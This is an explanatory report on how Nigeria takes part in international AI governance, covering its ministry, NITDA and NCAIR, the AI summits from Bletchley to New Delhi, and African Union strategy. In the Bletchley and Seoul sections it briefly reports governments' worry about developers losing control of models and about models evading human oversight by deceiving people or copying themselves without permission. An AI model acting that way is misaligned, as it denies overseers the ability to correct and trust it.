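# Nigeria in international AI governance: the AI summits, the African Union, the United Nations, and the roles of NITDA and NCAIR

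## Who represents Nigeria: the ministry, NITDA and NCAIR

Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has taken part since 2023 in most of the international forums where governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). It was one of three African states to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a British summit in November 2023. It has joined later summits in the series, belongs to the African Union, and votes in the United Nations General Assembly and in UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

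A government can take part in international AI governance by sending someone to a meeting, helping to write the resulting text, endorsing it, or carrying it out at home. Official announcements tend not to distinguish between these, so it helps to know which part of the Nigerian state did what.

Most of the work falls to a ministry, an agency under that ministry, and a research centre inside that agency.

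### The chain of authority

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (the ministry) sets AI policy. Its minister, Bosun Tijani, signs AI agreements for Nigeria when they require a minister's signature. He co-founded the Lagos technology hub Co-Creation Hub before he entered government in August 2023. He was still in office on 3 November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported his speech on private investment. Under the 1999 constitution, the president establishes ministerial offices and assigns government business to them. No act of parliament created the ministry, and the president can move responsibility for AI elsewhere.

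The ministry's brief gives it influence over other regulators. The telecoms regulator had written an Internet Code of Practice that would, from August 2026, require internet providers to notify it before using AI tools that affect network management or customers. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that in July the ministry told regulators not to change the rules on internet platforms and similar matters until it had produced a single national policy. Buza and Taha could not say whether the code would start on time.

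The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) carries out the ministry's policy. The NITDA Act of 2007 gives it the job of planning, standardising and regulating information technology in Nigeria. Its director-general is Kashifu Inuwa. Since February 2025, according to Buza and Taha, federal institutions have needed NITDA's approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more.

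The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is part of NITDA. The government set it up in November 2020 without a founding act. Buza and Taha describe it as the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance, but "governance" overstates its role because NCAIR has no statutory power to make rules. Any regulatory authority behind it belongs to NITDA.

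The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents Nigeria separately, through the embassies and permanent missions to the UN that it runs. The mission in New York casts Nigeria's vote on General Assembly resolutions and can make the country a co-sponsor by adding its name to a draft before adoption. A permanent delegation does the equivalent work at UNESCO in Paris. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a foreign minister can conclude a treaty for the state without producing special authority, but a communications minister cannot. Non-binding summit declarations don't require such authority, which is one reason Tijani's ministry can run summit diplomacy largely by itself. Premium Times' *Tinubu swears in power, foreign affairs ministers* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Bianca Odumegwu-Ojukwu, was promoted from minister of state after Yusuf Tuggar resigned to seek his party's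 nomination in Bauchi State.

### What the different texts commit Nigeria to

A summit declaration is a political statement. Delegates agree on the wording, the host publishes it with a list of supporting countries, and there is usually no procedure for checking on those countries later.

A UNESCO recommendation involves more formal procedure. The General Conference adopts it by majority vote. UNESCO's constitution then requires each member state to submit the text to its competent authorities within a year and to report on what it has done, but the content is only advisory.

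General Assembly resolutions are also advisory for governments, whether the Assembly adopts them by vote or by consensus. They can have direct effect inside the UN, which is how an August 2025 resolution created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

The AI declarations that Nigeria has signed are not legally binding, and neither are UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI or the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI. Buza and Taha report, however, that in November 2025 Nigeria ratified a binding treaty relevant to AI, the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area. Its parties must develop governance frameworks for the safe and responsible use of emerging technologies. Under section 12 of Nigeria's constitution, a treaty has the force of domestic law only to the extent that the National Assembly enacts it, so until the Assembly does so, the protocol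 binds Nigeria only towards the other parties.

### The National AI Strategy

The government's main statement of AI policy is the National AI Strategy, a non-binding plan for 2025 to 2029. According to *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, a compilation of activities published by NCAIR (2026), work began at a workshop on 15–18 April 2024, where about 120 Nigerian experts from home and the diaspora wrote a first draft. After consultation and technical review, the ministry published the final text in September 2025.

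The text was already a little old by then. In the later part of the reference list in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, nearly every web source has the same access date, 13 June 2024. The list of contributors has 151 entries, with one person listed twice, and most come from universities and companies. Huawei has seven, Meta and Microsoft five each, UNESCO four, NITDA three and the ministry one. Nobody from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs appears. The credits at the end list Tijani under "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, the national director of NCAIR, under "modelling".

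According to Buza and Taha, the strategy used three outside texts as reference points: the UNESCO Recommendation, the Bletchley Declaration, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST. So the declaration Nigeria signed at Bletchley did influence domestic policy, if only as a citation. The strategy's three objectives concern economic growth and competitiveness, social inclusion, and technological leadership, and it sets out 34 implementation strategies to meet them. In their summary, Buza and Taha mention no provision on who should speak for Nigeria abroad.

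It is hard to tell from the government's own reporting how much of the strategy it has carried out. The 2026 NCAIR compilation reports that AI training has reached more than 700,000 Nigerians and that investment commitments exceed $1.85 billion, but it also includes the work of companies, charities and state governments. Tijani acknowledges in his foreword that not every activity in the volume can or should be attributed to the strategy.

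### No AI statute, and several bills

Nigeria has no law specifically on AI, but general statutes apply to some aspects of it. The most relevant is the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. It also requires data controllers to let people contest such decisions and obtain human intervention.

Several bills would go further. Buza and Taha list these as of July 2026:

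- SB 731, introduced in the Senate in February 2025, would create a National AI Commission as a standalone regulator.
- HB 1810, in the House of Representatives since October 2024, merges four earlier proposals and would create a National AI Regulatory Authority.
- HB 2567, introduced in the House in October 2025, would set rules for the ethical development, deployment and governance of AI.

SB 731 and HB 1810 each propose a new regulator that could take over work NITDA now claims. The bills' full texts are not public, so it is difficult to say how the new regulators would relate to NITDA and NCAIR, or which body would deal with foreign counterparts.

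A broader bill seemed closest to passing. The ministry proposed the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in 2024, mainly to give electronic transactions and signatures the same legal weight as paper. On 9 July 2026, THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) quoted Senator Shuaib Salisu, chairman of the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, as saying that the bill was in its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks". He read out a clause promising a regulatory framework for AI, and said that the bill sorts AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements for deployment. Buza and Taha, writing a month later, record only the first reading, in July 2024, and class the bill among those that do not regulate AI directly. The senator is better placed to know about the readings and the amended text, but his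 timetable seems to have been too optimistic, since no report of the bill's passage had appeared by early December 2026.

Salisu also said the drafting had taken so long because his committee amended the bill again in 2026 to bring it into line with a treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

Meanwhile, the agencies rely on guidance and warnings. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), the analyst Adetokunbo Abiola describes how fraudsters cloned a popular Nigerian influencer's voice to advertise a scheme that took people's data and savings. He also cites a NITDA notice of 5 October 2026 that warned Nigerians against giving their national identity and bank verification numbers to AI platforms.

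### The National AI Trust

A National AI Trust might also have had a part in representing Nigeria, but published accounts differ on whether it exists. Buza and Taha write that the government established the Trust in February 2025, with ten members drawn from AI experts and ministers. The NCAIR compilation of April 2026 also lists it as established, but gives no founding document, members or decisions, only a link to a news story. In June 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Tijani had "launched his vision" for a National AI Trust, the first institution of its kind in the world.

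It is odd that the vision for the Trust was launched sixteen months after the Trust itself. The story cited in the compilation also calls the Trust a world first, so these are probably two announcements of one project. Most likely, the government named a group of advisers in early 2025 and the minister was still working out in mid-2026 what institution they should belong to, though the June proposal may be for something larger under the same name. In either case, the Trust has no statutory basis. Its stated purpose is strategic guidance on AI development, investment and responsible adoption, which is domestic work, and there is no record of it signing, negotiating or attending anything for Nigeria.

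### The agencies at work

NITDA does a lot of international work under its own name. In November 2025 it hosted ICEGOV, an annual conference on digital government linked to the United Nations University, in Abuja. It has also taken part in the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN process that began with summits in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. NITDA is a natural participant because it works on similar subjects, but the review is a General Assembly process, and Nigeria's UN mission formally represents the country there.

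The same limit applies to a keynote Inuwa gave in September 2026 at a high-level dialogue on technology and social business, held during the General Assembly's 81st session. The audience included the Assembly's president, the president of Timor-Leste and the prime minister of Bhutan. Inuwa argued that wider access to AI is not enough if people only consume it, and that systems should reflect the languages and values of the people they serve. His example was a farming assistant that could help with weather, soil and crop problems where expert advice is scarce. He set out four pillars of Nigeria's approach: connect, skill, compute and create. The speech, as described in *UNGA 81* (Ajasa, 2026), stated national priorities on a prominent platform, but it was not a national statement in the Assembly hall and does not commit the government to anything.

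NCAIR was more prominent a month later, as the partner for an executive workshop on AI governance run by the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body. A British government programme for digital access paid for the workshop. Officials and regulators studied two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), dated 23 October, reports that Ajala spoke "on behalf of the Nigerian Government" at the closing reception in Abuja and called for a permanent community of practice across government. When the British diplomat Grace Bell listed the Nigerian institutions her government works with, she named NITDA, the Standards Organisation of Nigeria and the ministry, but not NCAIR.

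### Ajala's two posts

Olubunmi Ajala is an economist and data scientist who used to work at Coventry University in England. He has served simultaneously as national director of NCAIR, a post within NITDA two levels below the minister, and as the minister's technical adviser on AI, research and data. ICEGOV's *Olubunmi Ajala*, a biography for the 2025 conference, gives both titles and says he was Nigeria's delegate to the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and to UNESCO talks on AI ethics in Slovenia. It also mentions his work on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that followed from the Bletchley summit.

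He probably still holds both posts. He held the NCAIR post as of October 2026, though the report of the standards workshop calls him "National Coordinator" and earlier documents call him "National Director". The latest dated use of the adviser title is in the NCAIR compilation of April 2026. There is no report that he has given it up, and an article about an NCAIR workshop would not necessarily mention it.

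Ajala's two posts explain much of the confusion over who represents Nigeria. One account of a meeting may name NCAIR as the participant and another may name the ministry, though both can be describing Ajala. For example, the entry on the safety report in NCAIR's own compilation identifies him as technical adviser to the minister and omits his directorship of NCAIR.

### Does NCAIR represent Nigeria?

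Mostly it does not, at least not in its own name. The compilation and the press between them identify the Nigerian side in eight events and projects with foreign or international partners since 2024:

- The ministry co-hosted a conference on inclusive AI in Lagos with the US State Department in September 2024.
- NITDA ran a start-up accelerator with Meta.
- NITDA held a digital policy dialogue with the German development agency GIZ.
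- NITDA hosted ICEGOV, with Ajala as local focal point under his NCAIR title.
- Ajala advised on the safety report, as the minister's adviser.
- The ministry and NCAIR worked with Meta and the Nigerian firm Publica AI on GovGuide, a multilingual assistant for government services that the government unveiled in May 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026).
- Inuwa spoke for NITDA during the General Assembly.
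- NCAIR partnered the British Standards Institution.

NCAIR is named in three of the eight cases and was the main Nigerian partner only in the standards workshop. None of the three produced an agreement between governments. The sample is small and uneven, but it relies on NCAIR's own publication and so might be expected to overstate the centre's role, which makes the low count more persuasive.

The centre's name is easier to find on technical work. N-ATLAS, a government-backed language model for Nigerian languages, is hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under an NCAIR account, while the compilation's source for the launch is the ministry's website. This fairly reflects the usual arrangement, in which NCAIR supplies the expertise and often the representative, and the ministry or NITDA supplies the authority.

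Not every Nigerian position on AI goes through this chain. Buza and Taha note that the Nigeria Data Protection Commission endorsed a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities on AI-generated images of identifiable people made without their consent. The commission is a regulator with its own statute, and it endorsed the statement in its own name.

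## The AI summits: from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and Nigeria has endorsed most of the texts that came out of them.

| Text | Date | Supporters at publication | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
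| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 countries | Yes |
| Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest | 11 February 2025 | 10 countries | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | No |

### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the first summit, on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm.

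The governments saw serious risks from people deliberately misusing the models and from developers losing control of models that do not act as humans intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier models would amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. An earlier paragraph of the declaration covers more familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content.

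They then set an agenda in two parts. The first is to identify the risks that countries share and maintain a common scientific, evidence-based understanding of them as the technology improves. The second is for countries to build their own risk-based policies, along with more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and expertise inside government. The policy part is looser because countries' approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

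The governments agreed that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but sets no deadline or penalty. The governments also resolved to cooperate, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and meet again in 2024.

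In general terms, the governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the digital divide, but the declaration contains no money for this. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million to support responsible AI with innovators and institutions across Africa, according to *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement from the British technology department to the UK Parliament. This initiative is probably the "global partnership" on AI for development that Buza and Taha say Nigeria joined.

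Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African states listed as supporters of the Bletchley Declaration. Rwanda had gone furthest at home. It had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million for it over five years, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. Nigeria planned to write a strategy and had a new scheme offering grants of 5 million naira each to 45 start-ups and researchers.

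The published Bletchley declaration has no signatures, only a list of these countries under the words "The countries represented were". British ministers and others still say the countries "signed" it, so attending the summit was almost the same as signing.

### What Tijani said there

Tijani spoke mostly about opportunity. In a comment that British diplomats in Lagos released with the news, quoted in Arise News' *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI*, he said "Our duty as policymakers is to ensure that our nation can participate". He wanted Nigeria to create value from AI and build its capacity with long-standing allies. In his summit speech, quoted by Condia, he called AI a historic chance to spread knowledge for global development and said people must stay conscious of the need for "safe ethical and inclusive development".

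Neither quotation mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though both are short extracts and he may have covered these elsewhere. Tijani's emphasis differs from the declaration's, but this does not amount to disagreement, since the declaration also opens with the benefits of AI. He was in effect giving more weight to its paragraph on developing countries than to its paragraph on frontier risk. Other participants probably shared his emphasis, as the British statement to Parliament records "a range of views" among them on which risks should come first.

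### The International AI Safety Report

The most concrete follow-up to Bletchley was a report on what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Britain asked the 30 countries it had invited to the summit, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), to nominate members of Bengio's expert advisory panel. Brazil chose a computer science professor, Japan a Sony executive, and Nigeria a government adviser, Ajala. He is Nigeria's only member on the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Kenya and Rwanda have the other two African seats.

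Members advise the chair on the report's content and are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, but they do not write the report. Bengio and the writing team decide what goes in. The procedures, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises in a notice, call for efforts to reach consensus and allow the report to record dissent where differences remain. Ajala could therefore comment on a draft, press a Nigerian concern and ask for any unresolved objection to appear in the report, but he could not veto a finding.

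The other Nigerian adviser, Olubayo Adekanmbi, runs Data Science Nigeria, an organisation that trains people in AI. NCAIR says both men took part in the report's "global expert advisory process" but does not specify which editions. Adekanmbi is not on the panel list, but the interim and January 2025 editions list him as a senior adviser. Senior advisers contributed as individual experts, not as government representatives. Ajala was on the panel for the January 2025 edition and was still listed that July, when work on the second edition was under way, so he probably advised on both. It is unclear whether Adekanmbi also worked on the second edition.

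NCAIR's entry presents their participation as a sign of "Nigeria's growing voice" but does not mention any advice that Ajala or Adekanmbi gave. Ajala was also the technical editor of the volume in which the entry appears, and Adekanmbi was its content lead.

### Seoul: two texts with different supporters

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders and ministers met on different days and issued different documents. The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders, and Nigeria was not among them, although Buza and Taha write that Nigeria adopted a "Declaration" there. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists its supporters as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU.

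These governments backed the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, and wanted the institutes to form networks. They also issued an annex on scientific cooperation, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were not party to either document.

All three joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day. It is more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks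 would become severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

Only part of this applied to Nigeria. Ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but no Nigerian company develops one. They also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This covers Nigeria, where people use foreign chatbots every day, but Nigeria has not yet set up such a framework.

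Some of the statement fits Nigerian interests well. Ministers said that safety tests should take account of different cultures and languages, and they promised to support AI education and research with developing countries. The text does not show whether the Nigerian delegation proposed any of this, and nearly any government outside the English-speaking world might have wanted the line about languages.

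### Paris: a broad statement and a smaller charter

By February 2025, the summits' focus had shifted. The Paris summit statement begins with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* also mentions market concentration and the future of work among the statement's themes. The statement set no thresholds for severe risk, so the plan ministers had made in Seoul was not carried out in Paris.

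Nigeria signed the Paris summit declaration, according to Arise News' *AI Paris Summit*, which relied on a French government release. The United States did not sign, nor did Britain, which had started the summit series. Nigeria was also a founding member of a platform for public-interest AI.

BOOM counted 58 signatory countries, while Buza and Taha write that more than 100 countries and international bodies adopted the statement. According to the statement's opening line, participants from over 100 countries gathered in Paris, so the larger figure looks like a count of those present. A few more governments may have signed later, but it is unlikely that forty did.

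Nigeria was one of only ten countries to adopt the second Paris text, the Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest. The others were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Slovenia and Switzerland. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025), they called for openness, accountability, good and accessible data, privacy protection, and AI that provides public goods anyone can use.

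The charter is closer to what Tijani had asked for at Bletchley than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria has since released its N-ATLAS language model for others to build on, which is in the spirit of the charter. But NCAIR's account of the model doesn't mention the charter, and the government might well have released the model without it.

### New Delhi: Nigeria is missing from the list

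The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further towards development. The declaration covers access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. Its short passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures", and the words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear. The governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy.

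Nigeria had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration by the end of May 2026. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) then had 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Twelve African states were on it, including Kenya, Rwanda, Egypt and Ethiopia. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye were missing from the list. Buza and Taha's review, published in August, also does not include the New Delhi declaration among the summit declarations in which Nigeria takes part.

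The government has given no public reason. A principled objection seems unlikely, since the declaration requires almost nothing and its priorities match Nigeria's. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that even the United States and China endorsed it. The Nigeria AI Collective, a network that Adekanmbi helps to coordinate, held a meetup and showcase at the summit, so Nigeria was not entirely absent. The most likely explanation is an administrative lapse. If so, Nigeria could still correct it by endorsing late, because India's list grew by four after the first announcement of 88.

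### What signing changed

In Nigeria, the clearest trace of the Bletchley summit is a reference to it in the National AI Strategy. The country does not appear to have a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. NCAIR does research and training, and NITDA approves government purchases. According to the British account of Bletchley, countries committed to state-led evaluation and safety research "depending on their circumstances", so Nigeria can say that it has not broken its commitment.

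Nigeria was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African founding member. Buza and Taha do not list the network among Nigeria's international initiatives in August 2026. In Seoul, six months before the network began work, Kenya had been in the same position as Nigeria, on the ministers' list but not the leaders', so absence from the leaders' session did not rule out membership.

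All this supports the view that signatures like Nigeria's are symbolic. The main duties in the Bletchley and Seoul texts fall on frontier AI developers, which Nigeria does not have, and on the governments that can regulate them. Those developers would have had the same duties if Nigeria had stayed away. Researchers have raised similar doubts about developing countries more widely. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) asks what 88 endorsements mean for governance led by the Global South. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credits countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia with shaping the tone of the New Delhi talks, "if not yet the substance".

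The usual argument for joining is that a country without frontier developers is still affected by their products, and that joining gives it evidence about the risks and a say in how others describe them. In a Google and Ipsos survey that NCAIR cites, 88% of Nigerian adults reported using AI chatbots, against a global average of 62%. Such surveys tend to reach people who are already online, so the true share is probably much lower, but in a country of Nigeria's size it would still mean tens of millions of users.

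Access to the evidence is a weak benefit, because the safety report is public and any official can read it. Having a voice matters more, because Ajala can comment before publication and most African governments have nobody on the panel who can. But he has his seat because Britain invited Nigeria, not because Nigeria signed. Britain also invited Mexico, which has a seat even though it is not on the Bletchley list of countries.

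A seat like this is useful mainly if people in Nigeria use the findings. NCAIR's compilation lists the report under "Research and Recognition", in an entry that mentions none of its findings.

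## The African Union and other African bodies

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, approved its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, more than a year before Nigeria published its own. The AU strategy is advisory, like most of the texts Nigeria has endorsed elsewhere. Nigeria joined the consensus behind it, and public records do not show that it did more.

### How the AU made its strategy

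The work goes back to 2019, when a committee of African communications ministers met in Egypt and called for a working group on AI and a common African position. In November 2023 the committee approved an outline of a strategy and asked the AU Commission, the union's executive arm, to speed up work on the full text so that the strategy could contribute to UN talks on a Global Digital Compact, according to an African Union media notice.

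The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, the same month that Nigerian experts were drafting the national strategy. A task force from AU departments, regional blocs and UN agencies guided the work, and UNESCO gave technical support.

More than 130 ministers and experts then met online from 11 to 13 June, and the ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) reports that they also endorsed the African Digital Compact, a broader statement of the continent's aims for digital technology. Ministers endorsed the Compact again in June 2026.

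Both texts then went to the AU's Executive Council, where foreign ministers normally represent member states. The Council approved them in Accra that July, according to Arthur-Mensah's *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*. Nigeria's communications ministry was therefore presumably responsible for the first decision and its foreign ministry for the second.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges more than 40 contributors by name but does not give their nationalities. No Nigerian ministry or agency appears among their institutions. The Commission also thanks unnamed experts from member states, so a Nigerian may well have helped. The AU's announcement of the June endorsement quotes its commissioner and the minister from Lesotho, but no Nigerian.

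Contributors from other African countries are easier to identify in Nigeria's AI strategy than Nigerian contributors are in the AU's. NCAIR lists one contributor from Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and another from the Global Center on AI Governance, an African research group. The Global Center's founder, Rachel Adams, contributed to the AU strategy.

### What the AU wants from its members

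The strategy has fifteen action areas. Most are about using AI and building what it needs. They cover public services, priority sectors such as farming and health, private firms, start-ups, data and computing, skills, research, and investment. The others deal with regulation, ethics, technical safety standards, media literacy, and cooperation inside and outside Africa.

Much of this work falls to national governments. The AU wants each of them to write an AI strategy, make AI a national priority, raise money for it at home, keep skilled people from leaving, and develop flexible rules for advanced systems. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance frameworks, writing national strategies, and finding funds. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

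Nigeria wrote its AI strategy on time, within the first phase. In 2024 the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. It put Nigeria in a second group of countries that had taken "significant steps".

The AU sorts the main risks of AI into four categories:

- Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling.
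- System-level risks are bias, discrimination and the loss of privacy.
- Structural risks include job losses, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and the use of creative work without permission.
- Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

None of the four categories covers developers losing control of advanced AI, which was a main concern at Bletchley. The strategy has a separate section on safety, which divides threats into digital, political and physical ones and cites a paper on generative AI that the British government published for the Bletchley summit. The AU also wants its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about the "existential risks of AI".

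One AU proposal goes further than the summit declarations. It would create an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The AU does not explain whether foreign developers would have to apply, and without them the board would have few such systems to review.

### How Nigeria's strategy compares

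| Area | Continental AI Strategy | Nigeria's strategy and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Independent oversight bodies, redress for harm, public registers of AI systems | Governance is one of five pillars; NITDA approves larger federal purchases; no AI regulator |
| Data | Open public data and common rules for moving data between countries | A data protection law and regulator since 2023 |
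| Language | Investment in AI for African languages | The N-ATLAS language model |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing and research centres | National infrastructure is one of five pillars |
| Safety | Technical standards, a centre of excellence, an annual conference, study of military AI | Draws on the US NIST risk framework and the Bletchley Declaration; no body that tests advanced models |

Nigeria and the AU are closest on language. The AU worries that models built mainly in English spread the outlook of richer countries and threaten Africa's linguistic diversity. Nigeria's language model, N-ATLAS, already addresses part of that concern.

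Nigeria was also fairly well prepared on data. The AU lists it as one of six African countries that had drafted broad data strategies by 2024. The AU wants cross-border data rules to follow the Malabo Convention, its 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, but Nigeria was not among the 15 states whose ratifications brought the treaty into force in 2023.

Nigeria falls furthest short of the AU's model in governance. The AU wants independent institutions that can enforce standards and give people a remedy when AI harms them, but NITDA answers to a minister who also promotes the AI industry. The Senate and House bills for a standalone regulator would bring Nigeria closer to the AU's model, depending on how independent the regulator was.

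The AU argues that most African countries are too small to build all their own infrastructure and should pool computing power and data. Nigeria's plan covers only Nigeria, and its objectives include technological leadership. The two approaches are compatible if Nigeria shares its capacity with neighbours or sells it to them, but they compete for the same scarce money and chips.

The AU also has a wider view of safety, which includes autonomous weapons, elections and the protection of children online. The NIST framework that Nigeria uses is mainly a method for organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their own systems. This makes it more practical for a ministry or a bank, but it gives little guidance on war.

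Nigeria probably did not adapt the AU's text, although the two have much in common. Nigeria's drafters last consulted most of their web sources on 13 June 2024, the day the ministers' session ended, and none of the last 44 entries in their reference list is an AU document. UNESCO is a more likely common influence, since it contributed to both texts.

### The Peace and Security Council

The AU's Peace and Security Council, a 15-member body that deals with conflicts, held its first meeting on AI the same day, 13 June, and asked the Commission for a study and an expert advisory group. In March 2025 the Council also called for a common African position and an African charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a think tank that follows the AU.

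The common position was still unfinished when the AU Peace and Security Council met again on 16 April 2026. In *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, the council asked the Commission to speed up work on it and asked states to carry out the continental strategy faster. The council also wanted AI tools in the AU's early warning system for conflicts. It called for a network of national AI centres, which could give NCAIR a formal role in African diplomacy.

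In one paragraph, the council supports industrial policies that keep data in the country and promote the disclosure of source code. This may be awkward for Nigeria because it has ratified the Digital Trade Protocol, which restricts such demands on companies from other African parties, though not on American or Chinese companies.

Nigeria has sat on the council since it began work in 2004, so it shares responsibility for the communiqué. The text does not mention Nigeria. Algeria, by contrast, publicised its contribution, and the Algeria Press Service's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026) reported the Algerian minister's speech the next day.

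Two Nigerians spoke at the meeting, but neither represented Nigeria. Bankole Adeoye, the AU's commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, read a statement from the Commission's chairperson. Samson Itodo, who runs the Nigerian pro-democracy organisation Yiaga Africa, briefed ministers as chair of the AU's advisory group on AI. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reports that the group has nine members and that Itodo will serve for four years. The group is helping to develop the common African position, so Itodo may have more influence on that position than any Nigerian official.

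Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcome the council's more cautious tone but want it to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, job losses, biometric surveillance, and the energy and water that data centres use. They also warn that different parts of the AU are making separate AI policies. This seems right, since the communications ministers, the security council and the Commission's departments each have their own text or group, and a country like Nigeria has to follow all of them through different ministries.

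### The Kigali summit and the Africa AI Council

Some of the most visible African work on AI happens outside the AU. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, with more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries, according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council*. Most African governments backed the resulting Africa Declaration on AI, a non-binding text best known for proposing a $60 billion fund. A year later, the Peace and Security Council was still asking the AU Commission to move faster on creating an African AI fund.

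The Africa AI Council has outlasted the summit. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, approved its creation on 3 April 2025 (Njoya, 2025, *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*). More than 400 people from 57 nationalities applied to join. Smart Africa worked with the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to choose the members, and announced them that November.

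Tijani holds Nigeria's seat. The other six ministers come from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a sponsored press release on allAfrica, lists eight independent members, four of whom work for Google, Microsoft, Orange and the Gates Foundation. The council can only make recommendations, and some of its members' employers would profit from the investment it is likely to recommend.

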